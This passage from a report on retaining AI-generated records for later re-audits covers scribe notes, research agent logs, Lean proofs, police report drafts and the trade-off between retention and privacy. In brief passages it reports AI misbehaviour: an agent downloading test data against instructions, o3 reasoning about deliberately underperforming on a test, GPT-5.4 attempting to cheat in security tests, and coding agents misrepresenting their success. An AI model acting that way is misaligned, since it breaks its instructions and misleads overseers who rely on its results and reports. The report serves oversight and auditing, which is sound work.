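More recent studies have examined the finished notes. Fox and colleagues gave the same 142 consultations, none with real patients, to three commercial scribes and compared the 565 resulting notes with the transcripts. AI reviewers proposed possible errors, and models from two different families then tried to refute each one. In 31.3% of the notes, at least one proposed error was not refuted. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. Two clinicians, one of them an author, checked separate samples and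 agreed with the AI on 32 of 33 confirmed errors.

The 31.3% error rate depends on one strict definition of an error. On a sample of the notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard. The scribes had no access to a patient record, and having it might have prevented some invented names and dates. Without errors of those two kinds, the overall rate falls to 24.8%. The researchers published every prompt, model version and confirmed error, so others can apply the same standard.

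AI scribes have made similar errors in ordinary use. Healthwatch England, a patients' organisation, found that they got drug names and diagnoses wrong, according to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026). Twenty-seven scribes were in use, and regulators treated none of them as a medical device.

Some errors are obvious from the note alone. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", or plant care. An auditor could also notice that a note records a physical examination during a telephone consultation, if the booking record survives. But Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist in San Francisco, describes a visit where the decision was to stop the drug tacrolimus because of serious side effects, and the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus". A year later, that sentence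 would look ordinary to anyone who had only the note. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* warns that a scribe can attribute words to the wrong speaker, for instance by recording a family history as the patient's own, and such a note may still read naturally.

Fox and colleagues could find errors like these because they had a transcript of every consultation. Auditors of real visits often have neither a transcript nor a recording. *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold* (2025), an account of an article in the New England Journal of Medicine, reports that most US healthcare institutions delete the transcript once the note is final, and that many never receive the recording. The institutions' main concern is that a patient's lawyer could use the transcript in a malpractice case.

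There are also better reasons to delete recordings. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* argues for preserving what patients actually said, but acknowledges that stored recordings create privacy and security risks. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* points out that patients mention friends and relatives, who never agreed to be part of a recording.

As a compromise, Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026) propose in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* that a clinic keep the audio under restricted access until the clinician has checked the transcript, or for a short fixed period of quality checks, and then delete it. The clinic would also keep a dated copy of the medical guidelines so that auditors can judge an old decision by the guidelines of its time. Anti-doping laboratories similarly test old samples for substances that were already banned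 when the samples were taken.

Keeping recordings for only a short period allows a check with today's methods but rules out a better one in ten years. Before deleting the recordings, clinics could check a random sample of visits and store the measured error rate with the notes. Later readers would then know roughly how many notes to distrust, though not which ones. A clinic could also ask some randomly chosen patients for permission to keep their recordings longer. Patients who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the sample may not be representative, but a small set of old recordings would be much more useful to a future auditor than none.

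### Research records that an auditor can search

AI-run research can produce so much material that even a complete record is hard to audit. The paper *DiscoveryAgent* compared records from three AI systems that had each built a program to classify stars of varying brightness. The researchers' own system, also called DiscoveryAgent, divides its work into separate queries and stores each with a written report and a snapshot of any code. Kosmos produced 50 bundles of notebooks, notes and results, and a general coding agent left everything in one growing folder.

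The researchers took 50 claims from each system's final report and altered 25 to make the results look better. They then asked AI auditors to find the altered claims using the system's record, and repeated the test with five different selections of claims. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of altered claims that an auditor finds with the share of its flags that are correct. The strongest auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's record. For comparison, an auditor that found 24 of the 25 altered claims and wrongly flagged one sound claim would score 0.96. Scores on the other two records were lower, and two weaker versions of GPT-5.6 trailed Sol by more on those records than on DiscoveryAgent's.

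When the auditors had only the reports, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores fell to 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.667, so GPT-5.6 Sol must have missed most of the altered ones. Readers usually have no reason to doubt an inflated number in a well-written report.

Audits sometimes missed errors even when the record was available. One altered claim gave the share of stars with data in a particular colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six audits of Kosmos's record caught it, because the dataset summary pointed to another file for the true value. In the coding agent's report, the researchers had removed a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the change. The evidence was still in the folder, but it was spread over several experiments.

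The researchers designed both DiscoveryAgent and the test, and the claims differed between systems, which could account for some of the gap. They report that the result held after they allowed for the difficulty and type of each alteration. The test also covers only mismatches between a report and its record, so it misses mistakes that an agent makes during the research and reports faithfully. In a genetics project, DiscoveryAgent grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so it treated every gene starting with "CD" as related. A later audit found this and cast doubt on that round's conclusion, but the auditor had to question the method as well as compare the numbers.

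A small study with people gave a similar result. Eight reviewers each had an hour to find errors that the researchers had inserted into a paper. Four had only the paper and code, and found an average of 0.25 errors. The other four also had the full record and an AI auditor, and found an average of 3.5. Because these four had both, it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the record and how much from the AI auditor.

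Saved versions also make repairs easier. In a project on proteins, an audit found that some of DiscoveryAgent's predictions came from test data the agent had downloaded against instructions. The researchers restored the version saved at the end of round five, strengthened the restrictions and continued from there.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, is unusually easy to re-audit. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, earlier results and a few basic assumptions. An auditor in 2040 would need the proof files, the right version of Lean and the libraries of earlier results that the proof uses. The auditor wouldn't need the model that wrote the proof or the log of its work, because neither affects whether the steps are valid.

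Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing step, so the auditor should confirm that a finished proof doesn't depend on one and that nobody has added an assumption just to make the proof easier. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines reviews of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. The public files specify the Lean version and list no missing steps in the main proofs.

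Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Someone could therefore prove in Lean that subtracting one natural number from another never gives a negative result, which is false for ordinary subtraction. In a research proof, a difference like this could be hidden in a definition that the main theorem uses indirectly.

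Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the statement in Lean, the theorem in the paper and the achievement described in the announcement. A successful check establishes only the Lean statement. To compare that statement with the paper's theorem, a later auditor needs the paper and all the formal definitions, and notes matching the two would help. The announced achievement also depends on what mathematicians had already proved.

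In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. According to the Xena Project, a mathematics blog about Lean, about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code, which leaves about 400 without any. Lean would reject a complete proof that depended on a step with the wrong sign, but it could accept a wrong sign in the theorem's own statement if the altered statement were also provable.

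For a manuscript without code, a re-audit means reading the argument again, and the file format can affect the result. An early review of one of OpenAI's August proofs reported an error in a formula. The review was based on text extracted from a PDF, and the extraction had dropped a bar over a symbol, which changed the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it after inspecting the typeset manuscript. Automated auditors will probably work from extracted text more often than people do, so authors should keep the original source file as well as the PDF.

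Reviewers' notes are also worth keeping if they specify what the reviewer checked, since a note with only "no errors found" doesn't help a later auditor decide where to start. One reviewer of the August results independently recalculated a central constant but wrote that they had not worked through every estimate, so a later auditor could start with the estimates.

### Why a new run does not replace the log

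If a log is missing, an auditor may be able to rerun the task on the same model. This can show what the model tends to do, but not what it did the first time.

The original model may also be unavailable, as METR found when it revised its time horizons. Customers may not know which version they used. Fox and colleagues had no version number for any of the three scribes, so they could record only the dates they collected the notes.

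Even with the same model, results can vary because language models usually choose each word partly at random. If an agent deletes an important file in 1% of its runs, the chance that it never does so in 20 new runs is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. An auditor who saw only 20 runs without a deletion would probably conclude that the agent was safe. Saving the random seed, the number that determines the random choices, can help, but only if the model and the software that runs it stay the same.

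The agent's tools may have changed as well. If an agent relied on a false web page in 2026 and someone corrected the page in 2027, a new run could produce a sound report, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the agent had made up the false claim in the old one.

Another problem is that some providers give customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. If the provider deletes the full text, running the model again won't recover it, because the new run will produce different reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues describe a run in which the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 included the option of deliberately underperforming on a test, before the model answered honestly. The final answer gave no sign of this, and another run might not include the same reasoning.

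### What the model weights would add

An auditor who has the model weights and a log containing the exact original input can recalculate how likely the model was to produce each word of its stored response. This could reveal that an agent which wrote "continue" had been almost as likely to write "stop". The auditor could also remove one document from the input and rerun the model to test whether that document had influenced the next action.

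Keeping the weights also lets auditors recompute the model's activations and examine them with methods invented later. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) found that activations in the part of Whisper that processes sound contain information about whether it will invent text. Adjusting these activations in a large version of Whisper reduced the rate of invented text on recordings without speech from 86.9% to 27.3%. The method may work less well when an invented sentence follows real speech. It also needs the audio, so even with the weights, an auditor couldn't use it on transcripts whose recordings Nabla deleted.

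Saving activations would take much more space than saving text. For a model with 60 layers that each produce 5,000 numbers per token (a word or part of a word), activations stored at two bytes per number would take 600 kilobytes per token, or 60 gigabytes for a log of 100,000 tokens. The text of the log would take about 0.4 megabytes. A model's 27 billion weights would take about 54 gigabytes at the same precision, and could be used with the text to regenerate the activations for every log the model produced. Keeping the weights and the text is therefore usually more practical.

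In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly to allow research on past models. The commitment makes later audits possible, but it doesn't give outside auditors access, and it may not outlast the company. Models with public weights, such as Whisper, are less likely to be lost because many people have copies. But each extra copy of a company's most capable models gives someone another chance to steal them. The company could instead keep the weights and run an outside auditor's tests itself, but the auditor would have to trust that it had used the right model.

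To reproduce a decision, the auditor needs the model's weights along with the system prompt, the program that splits text into tokens, the settings and any hidden reasoning that formed part of the input. Auditing an AI medical scribe may require two sets of weights, one for the speech recognition model and one for the model that writes the note.

The table compares these materials. The sizes are rough estimates, and the medical examples assume a 15-minute visit.

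| What to keep | Approximate size | Sensitivity of the content | Use to a later auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, settings and version numbers | Kilobytes | Usually low, but may include trade secrets | Judge whether an action was allowed, or repeat the run |
| Execution steps and tool results | 0.4 MB for 100,000 tokens of text | Often high, as they may include customer data or passwords | Find shortcuts, harmful actions and the source of a false claim |
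| Final output | Kilobytes to megabytes | Depends on the task | Grade the work again |
| Grader's input, rubric and decisions | Kilobytes per run | Usually low, but publication may reveal test answers | Separate grading errors from the agent's errors |
| Research data and saved versions of code | Megabytes to terabytes | High if the data concern people | Recalculate results, or resume from before an error |
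| Medical recording | 7 MB | Very high | Check the transcript |
| Medical transcript | 15 KB | Very high | Check the note |
| Lean proof and the libraries it uses | Kilobytes to gigabytes | Usually low | Check every step again |
| Model weights | 54 GB for 27 billion numbers | Very high for the most capable private models | Test what influenced a decision, or apply new methods to old logs |
| Activations | 60 GB for 100,000 tokens | May reveal the original text | Apply new methods if the weights are gone |

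## What do laws and providers require to be kept or deleted?

A law, a contract or a software setting usually determines how long an AI-generated record is kept, and the people who chose the retention period were rarely thinking about re-audits. In American policing, one company's design decision prevented anyone from checking what an AI system had written until a state law required police to keep the text.

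### AI-written police reports

Draft One, made by the US body-camera company Axon, turns the audio from an officer's recording into a draft police report. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement confirming the review, and submits the report or pastes it into the department's own records system. In July 2025, EFF, a digital rights group, reported that Draft One did not save its drafts, so the AI's version was lost once an officer pasted the text elsewhere and closed the window. If the report described a threatening gesture, nobody could later tell whether the officer had seen it or the AI had guessed it from the audio.

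Axon deliberately designed Draft One not to save drafts. One of its product managers said at a public discussion that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and the lawyers they work with. A colleague added that an officer using a word processor wouldn't have to save every version either. EFF replied that the drafts in a word processor are all one person's work, whereas a Draft One report has two authors.

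Axon's comparison is reasonable for the officer's own revisions but much weaker for the AI's draft, because a department needs that draft to measure how often the AI makes mistakes and how many of them officers catch. Axon (2025) describes doing a similar analysis itself, using a language model to assess the changes between drafts and submitted reports. The company could keep the resulting summaries, without personal details, for up to seven years. The departments could not do the same analysis because they had no stored drafts.

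### First draft or every draft?

California's SB 524, in force since 1 January 2026, requires police to keep AI drafts of reports, but accounts differ on which ones. LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025), a law firm's note to public agencies, tells them to keep all drafts. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) tells staff to keep the first draft.

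The sheriff's department is right. Section 13663 of the California Penal Code requires an agency to keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The section defines that draft as the "initial document or narrative produced solely by artificial intelligence" and does not require agencies to keep later drafts.

The confusion probably comes from the bill's history. The version introduced in February, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025), covered all drafts. By July, the version in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) covered only the first draft, although a police association was still objecting to the cost of keeping all of them. That version also required an audit trail identifying anyone who changed a report. LCW also lists this requirement, but it isn't in the final law.

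An auditor who has the first draft and the signed report can usually see what the officer changed. The comparison can mislead, however, if the officer generated more than one draft, which Draft One allows. If the first draft is accurate but the officer overlooks an invented threat in a longer second draft, an auditor who has only the first draft and the signed report would blame the officer for the AI's sentence. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the saved text both as the initial version and as the version the officer reviews before inserting it, and these may differ.

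The audit trail must identify who used the AI and which recordings the AI used, but it doesn't have to include the model's version. Section 13663 also doesn't require the agency to keep the recordings for as long as the report, so an auditor may have the draft but not the audio needed to check whether the AI misheard something. Another part of the Penal Code recommends keeping body-camera footage for at least 60 days, or two years if it shows an arrest or the use of force.

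Officers can also type or dictate extra details for Draft One to include in the draft. Axon doesn't store these details, and its audit trail records only that the officer provided some. If the first draft includes a false statement that is not in the recording, the statement could have come from either the officer or the AI.

### Are police keeping the drafts?

There is little evidence so far. Soon after the governor signed the law, a department using Draft One told KQED that it already had the audit trail but was still working with its vendor on how to store first drafts. Axon scheduled a storage feature for December 2025, but each department has to turn it on, according to Axon's May 2026 guide.

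A department that turns it on can still lose drafts. One optional setting deletes a draft when the department deletes the recordings it was based on, and Axon advises against using this setting where reports must be kept longer than recordings. In one of Axon's records systems, redacting a narrative as part of a partial seal deletes the whole original draft, unless someone has downloaded it first. A California department with the updated product could therefore still break the law because of the settings it chose or an ordinary sealing request.

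AI-assisted police reports have become easier to find. In 2025, the police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't list the reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months by searching for a disclosure sentence that each one contained. California now requires a disclosure in every AI-assisted report, which should make the same search possible there. Axon's guide also describes a usage report that covers all of a department's officers. EFF had not found such a report in 2025.

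The law requires every department, even one that doesn't use AI, to have a policy, according to an order from the San Diego Police Department (2025). San Diego's policy at first barred officers from using AI to write reports. In July 2026, the department asked companies about a tool for that purpose, with an estimated contract value of $500,000 to $3 million, according to *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* (McWhinney, 2026). These sources don't show how many departments have kept their first drafts, and section 13663 sets no penalty for losing one. EFF has said it will monitor compliance.

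### When AI material becomes a US federal record

US federal agencies follow a more general rule. On 21 August 2026, the National Archives, which oversees government records, issued its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, introduced in a *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers* (2026). Using an AI system doesn't by itself create a federal record. Under the guidance, whether AI material is a record depends on what an agency does with it, such as relying on it in a decision, circulating it or saving it in an official system.

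If an agency employee asks a chatbot questions for a paper, then changes topic and never uses the answers, the questions and answers are probably not records, even if the chatbot has logged them. If the agency's security staff later copy the log to investigate the employee, the copy becomes a record. Conversations that stay on an outside company's platform don't necessarily count as material the agency has received. Commercial software such as ChatGPT is not a record unless the agency has significantly modified it.

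An agency may delete a non-record at any time, but it needs an approved schedule to destroy a record. Two categories of records allow very early destruction. Transitory records are those the agency needs for less than 180 days and has no legal or financial duty to keep, and it may destroy them once it no longer needs them. Intermediary records are those used to create a later record, and the agency may destroy them once the later record exists.

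### A mistake found five years later

To test the rule, suppose that in 2026 an employee of a transport agency has an AI system summarise 300 bridge inspections. The summary wrongly lists a damaged bridge as sound. The employee saves the summary and uses it to write an official report on which bridges to repair first. In 2031, researchers discover that this AI system often misread tables with a certain layout, and the agency wants to check its old reports.

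| Material from 2026 | Likely status | What the agency may have in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Official report | Record, with the usual period for such reports | The report, if that period is longer than five years |
| Inspection reports | Records with their own periods | The reports, if those periods are long enough |
| AI summary | Intermediary record | Nothing, if staff deleted it when the official report was finished |
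| Saved prompt | Probably a transitory or intermediary record | Probably nothing |
| Log on the AI company's platform | Probably not a record | Whatever the company kept |

If the official report and the inspections survive, an auditor can compare them and find the damaged bridge. Without the AI's summary, the auditor can't tell whether the AI or the employee made the mistake, or whether the newly discovered fault caused it. The auditor would also have trouble choosing which other reports to check. A report's retention period is the same whether or not staff used AI, and the guidance doesn't require a label like California's.

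The 180-day test depends on someone predicting how long the agency will need a record. For a latent error, this prediction is likely to be wrong, because the agency doesn't yet know it has a reason to look again.

The guidance permits early destruction but does not require it. The schedule for intermediary records allows an agency to keep them for as long as it has a business use for them. An agency could decide that it has a business use for AI summaries used in safety decisions for ten years. In a similar example from the guidance, an agency keeps the prompts from an AI search for requested documents because it may have to defend the search in court. The transport agency would have to make this choice in 2026, before it knew about the fault.

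### AI laws in the EU, California and New York

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for logs and for documents about high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The general-purpose AI code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, offers a voluntary way to meet the Act's duties for models such as those behind chatbots. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover the developers of the most capable models.

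| Rule | What the company must keep | Minimum period | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, logs | Automatic logs of events relevant to risks and monitoring | Six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, technical documentation | Descriptions of the system's design, data, testing and changes | Ten years after the system goes on the market | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Code of practice, model documentation | Descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards | Ten years after the model goes on the market | August 2025 |
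| Code of practice, serious incidents | Information gathered about each incident | Five years | August 2025 |
| SB 53 | Full versions of safety documents published with redactions | Five years | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Full versions of safety documents published with redactions | Five years | January 2027 |

The duties for high-risk systems were originally due in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

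Most of these duties concern documents about a system, and those documents can survive long after the company has deleted all the system's outputs. An auditor in 2036 might learn from 2028 technical documentation how a hiring system worked and how well it scored in testing, but not how it assessed a particular applicant. Virginia's crime laboratory could not have cleared Marvin Anderson with its 1982 manuals alone, because the evidence was on the swab.

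The logs that the AI Act requires are closer to what an auditor needs, but they only have to be kept for six months unless another law or the system's purpose calls for longer. The unit error in the thermoelectric project was discovered about six months after the analyses finished. The project's agents were not high-risk systems, but a company that deleted its files after six months could have lost the evidence just before someone noticed the error. The Act also doesn't generally require logs to contain the full input and output, but for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, logs must include the input data that led to a match and identify the people who verified the result.

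The code of practice does require developers who sign it to share some outputs with the EU's AI Office. Before releasing a model that could pose a systemic risk, they must send a report with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. Random selection prevents a company from choosing its best runs, but five samples can easily miss cheating. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of its runs in UK AISI's security tests. At that rate, five random samples would include at least one attempt only about 53% of the time.

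New York's legislature passed a stronger rule, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them, and to keep the records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to SB 53, and the amended law has California's narrower duty instead. The original wording covered the test procedure and results, so a company might have complied without keeping every log.

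### What AI providers delete

For most uses of AI, no law requires data to be kept or deleted, so retention usually depends on the provider's policy. In 2025, OpenAI normally kept the inputs and outputs of its API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models, for 30 days to detect abuse, then deleted them. Approved customers could have a zero-retention contract, under which OpenAI didn't store the content after answering.

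These contracts don't stop the customer from keeping its own copy. A hospital using a zero-retention service can store every response on its own computers, but it can't store what it never received, such as the full reasoning behind a summary. If a customer keeps no copy because it assumes the provider has a backup, the text may be gone when someone finds an error in the second month.

Anthropic's policy in 2025 made an exception for content that its safety systems had flagged as breaking the rules, allowing the company to keep the content for up to two years and the systems' scores for up to seven. After two years, the text would be gone, so no one could use a better detector to re-check the old score.

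### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

A court can override a provider's deletion policy. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and one question is how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its promises to users, but a district judge upheld it in June.

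The order applied only to data that still existed, not to chats OpenAI had already deleted. It also excluded customers with zero-retention contracts and the versions of ChatGPT for large companies and universities. The resulting archive was enormous but was not a random sample of ChatGPT use.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, except for accounts the publishers had identified. OpenAI went back to its normal deletion periods but still had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order. It said only a small legal and security team could access them.

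The publishers then sought a different set of logs. They had asked for 120 million chats, and OpenAI had offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats, arguing that almost all of the chats in it had nothing to do with the case. Wang ordered OpenAI to provide the whole sample in November 2025, and the district judge agreed in January 2026.

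Both sides of the argument about keeping logs can cite the case. Nobody can measure how often a system did something wrong if the provider has deleted the outputs. But the people in those 20 million chats had no part in the dispute, and most probably never imagined that a newspaper's experts might read what they wrote.

### The case for deletion

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally allows an organisation to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires, and the organisation must specify that purpose when it collects the data. The possibility that someone may invent a better way to find errors is hardly a specific purpose, since it would justify keeping almost anything forever. The law allows longer storage for scientific research and statistics, but only with safeguards.

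Data that an organisation has deleted can't leak from its computers. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had left a database of more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories, open to anyone on the internet. Leaks can seriously harm the people whose records were kept. In 2020, a criminal who had stolen the records of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, blackmailed patients with notes from their sessions.

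AI logs also contain information about many people who never consented to its collection. Someone who asks a chatbot how to help a suicidal friend creates a record about the friend. An agent that reads a mailbox to arrange a meeting may copy messages from hundreds of people into its log. These people can't ask the company to delete the data because they don't know it exists.

Auditors want to keep old material for re-audits because future methods will extract more from it, but those methods may also extract more about people, which strengthens the privacy case against keeping it. A recording useful today only for checking a doctor's note might later reveal early signs of disease in the patient's voice. Nobody can properly consent to an analysis before it exists. People who expect permanent storage may also stop telling doctors or chatbots things they need to discuss.

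All this has to be weighed against the possible benefit of having the logs for a re-audit, which most logs will never be part of. Until a log is deleted, it can be stolen or obtained by court order.

These arguments don't apply equally to every record. The first draft of a police report contains much the same personal information as the signed report, which the department keeps. Deleting the draft therefore does little for the privacy of the people in it and mainly protects the department and Axon from awkward questions. US hospitals delete transcripts for a similar reason, fear of malpractice cases, although patients also have a real privacy interest there. An organisation that cites privacy as a reason for deletion should be able to say whose privacy it protects.

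### Would a small sample be enough?

The simplest answer to the privacy objection is to keep fewer logs. Suppose a company produces 10 million logs a year, keeps 3,000 chosen at random, and deletes the other 99.97%. If a future auditor checked the sample with a method that catches every error and found none, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 0.1%. If the method caught only 60% of errors, the limit would be about 0.17%. The 20 million chats in the New York Times case are far more than an auditor would need for this kind of estimate.

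A sample will probably miss rare errors. If one log in 100,000 contains a dangerous mistake, the company has about 100 such logs, and the chance that the sample includes even one is about 3%. A sample also can't help a particular person, such as a patient who suspects that an AI scribe invented a diagnosis and needs the record of that visit. For decisions with serious effects on individuals, such as arrests or medical treatment, random sampling can therefore supplement keeping each individual's record but can't replace it.

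### Redaction and restricted access

Removing names protects users' identities less than people often expect. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, replacing each name with a number. Within days, New York Times reporters identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a widow in Georgia, from her searches about her town and people with her surname. A long conversation with a chatbot usually contains many more clues to who the user is than a list of searches.

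Redaction can also remove the errors an auditor is looking for. Fox and colleagues found that AI scribes sometimes invent names and dates, which an auditor couldn't check in a transcript with every name and date blacked out. Replacing each name with a consistent label, such as "Doctor 1", preserves more of the evidence. An auditor could still see that the scribe had confused two doctors, but not that it had misspelled a drug name that the redaction software mistook for a surname.

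Under restricted access, the organisation keeps the full log but lets only a few people read it, usually for an approved purpose. This protects well against curious employees but less well against a thief who steals an authorised person's password. A court may still order the organisation to hand over the log. The protection also depends on future managers keeping the restriction in place, perhaps after a takeover or bankruptcy.

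### Sealing logs until a better method exists

Encryption can make the promise harder to break. The company encrypts the log and divides the key between several people or organisations, so that no one of them can open it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 42. The company secretly picks a slope, say 5, and draws the line

y = 42 + 5x

The company gives the point (1, 47) to its lawyers, (2, 52) to an outside auditor and (3, 57) to a privacy organisation. It then destroys its copy of the key. Any two of the three can draw the line and read the key where x is zero. For example, the auditor and the privacy organisation find a slope of 57 − 52 = 5, so the key is 52 − 2 × 5 = 42. One point alone reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it can cross x = 0 at any value. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic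 that wraps around, but the principle is the same.

The three holders could agree in advance on when to open the log, for example once someone has published a new detection method, measured its sensitivity on planted errors and shown that it needs the original text. If one holder loses its share or goes out of business, the other two can still open the log. If two are lost, nobody can open it, so a long-lived archive needs more holders and a way to replace them.

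A log can also be locked so that it opens by itself after a certain time. In 1996, Ronald Rivest, Shamir and David Wagner described a time-lock puzzle, which hides a key behind a calculation that a computer must do one step after another, so adding computers doesn't help. The delay is hard to set because it depends on how fast computers become. In 1999, Rivest published a puzzle of about 80 trillion steps that he expected to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary computer for about three and a half years. A time lock is also a poor fit for a re-audit, because it opens whether or not anyone has a better method, and nobody can cancel it if the contents turn out to be more sensitive than expected.

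Divided keys make deletion easier too. If the holders destroy their shares on an agreed date, every copy of the log becomes unreadable, including forgotten backups. A company that gives each person's records a separate key can also honour one person's deletion request without affecting other people's records.

Sealing doesn't fully answer the privacy objection. A sealed log is still personal data under the GDPR as long as someone can open it, so the company still needs a specific purpose and an end date. A court might also order the holders to combine their shares. If a signature method weakens, the archive can add a new timestamp in time, but it can't re-encrypt a copy of the log that thieves have already taken. They can keep that copy until someone breaks the cipher.

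For private chats and medical recordings, the most defensible approach is probably to keep a small random sample, sealed with divided keys that are destroyed on a fixed date. Ten years, the limit in anti-doping, would be a reasonable starting point. The people in the sample would bear a small privacy risk for everyone else's benefit, so the company should tell users about the sample and let them refuse. It should also record how many refused, so a later auditor can judge how far to trust the result.

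## When is a second audit worth its cost?

A company that keeps AI-generated records for ten years pays for storage and risks a leak so that it can run a second audit, which may never happen. If it deletes the records, it saves money but can't audit them again when a better method appears. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, starting with decisions about land.

### The value of waiting before an irreversible act

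Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. An owner who preserves the land can still build on it in ten years, but one who builds now cannot act on later evidence that people would have preferred the forest. A planner who ignores this difference will develop too readily, even if they are not averse to risk.

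Preserving an archive can have what economists call quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. This value exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more. Deleting an archive usually meets the first two conditions, but it fails the third if the records never contained the evidence that a later method would need.

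### A worked example

Suppose a company has a million AI-written summaries of customer cases. All the figures here are invented. Storing the summaries and their source material for ten years costs $200,000. There is a 50% chance that somebody will develop a method that finds every error, and using it on the archive would cost $100,000. One summary in 100 is wrong, which makes 10,000 errors. By the time of the audit, the company can still correct 20% of them, and each correction is worth $500.

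The 2,000 corrections would be worth $1 million, so the expected value of keeping the archive is

0.5 × ($1,000,000 − $100,000) − $200,000 = $250,000

If no method arrives, the company skips the audit and loses only the cost of storage.

*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) separates the net value of preserving something, here $250,000, from the quasi-option value, which is the value of being able to learn while it is preserved. If the company had to commit today to paying for the audit, whether or not the method arrived, keeping the archive would be worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − $100,000 − $200,000, or $200,000. The quasi-option value is therefore $50,000, because waiting to see whether the method arrives saves the $100,000 audit fee half the time.

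Now suppose only 5% of the errors can still be corrected. The corrections would be worth $250,000, and the company would expect to lose $125,000 by keeping the archive. The quasi-option value would still be $50,000, but that is too little to pay for the storage.

The table shows how far each assumption could change, with the others fixed, before keeping the archive stopped being worthwhile.

| Assumption | In the example | Break-even value |
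|---|---|---|
| Chance that a method arrives | 50% | 22% |
| Share of records with an error | 1% | 0.5% |
| Share of errors that the company can still put right | 20% | 10% |
| Value of each correction | $500 | $250 |
| Cost of using the method | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| Cost of storage for ten years | $200,000 | $450,000 |

The error rate, the correctable share and the value of a correction are multiplied, so halving any one of them eliminates the gain. The correctable share probably matters most, because it falls while the company waits. If it is 20% after two years and halves every four years, it will be 5% after ten. The company can also estimate this share now from how long its cases usually stay open, whereas it can't measure the rate of an error that no method detects. Results from current tools do show that 1% is not an extreme assumption for some kinds of record. *Measuring coding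 agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents had seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions.

The company can reconsider keeping the archive partway through the ten years. After eight years it has spent $160,000, which it can't get back, and the remaining two years will cost $40,000. If 5% of the errors are still correctable, an audit would net $150,000, so keeping the archive is worthwhile if the chance that a method arrives in those two years is above about 27%. Once the correctable share drops below 2%, the audit would cost more than the corrections are worth, and the company would have no financial reason to keep the archive even if storage were free.

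### What the simple version leaves out

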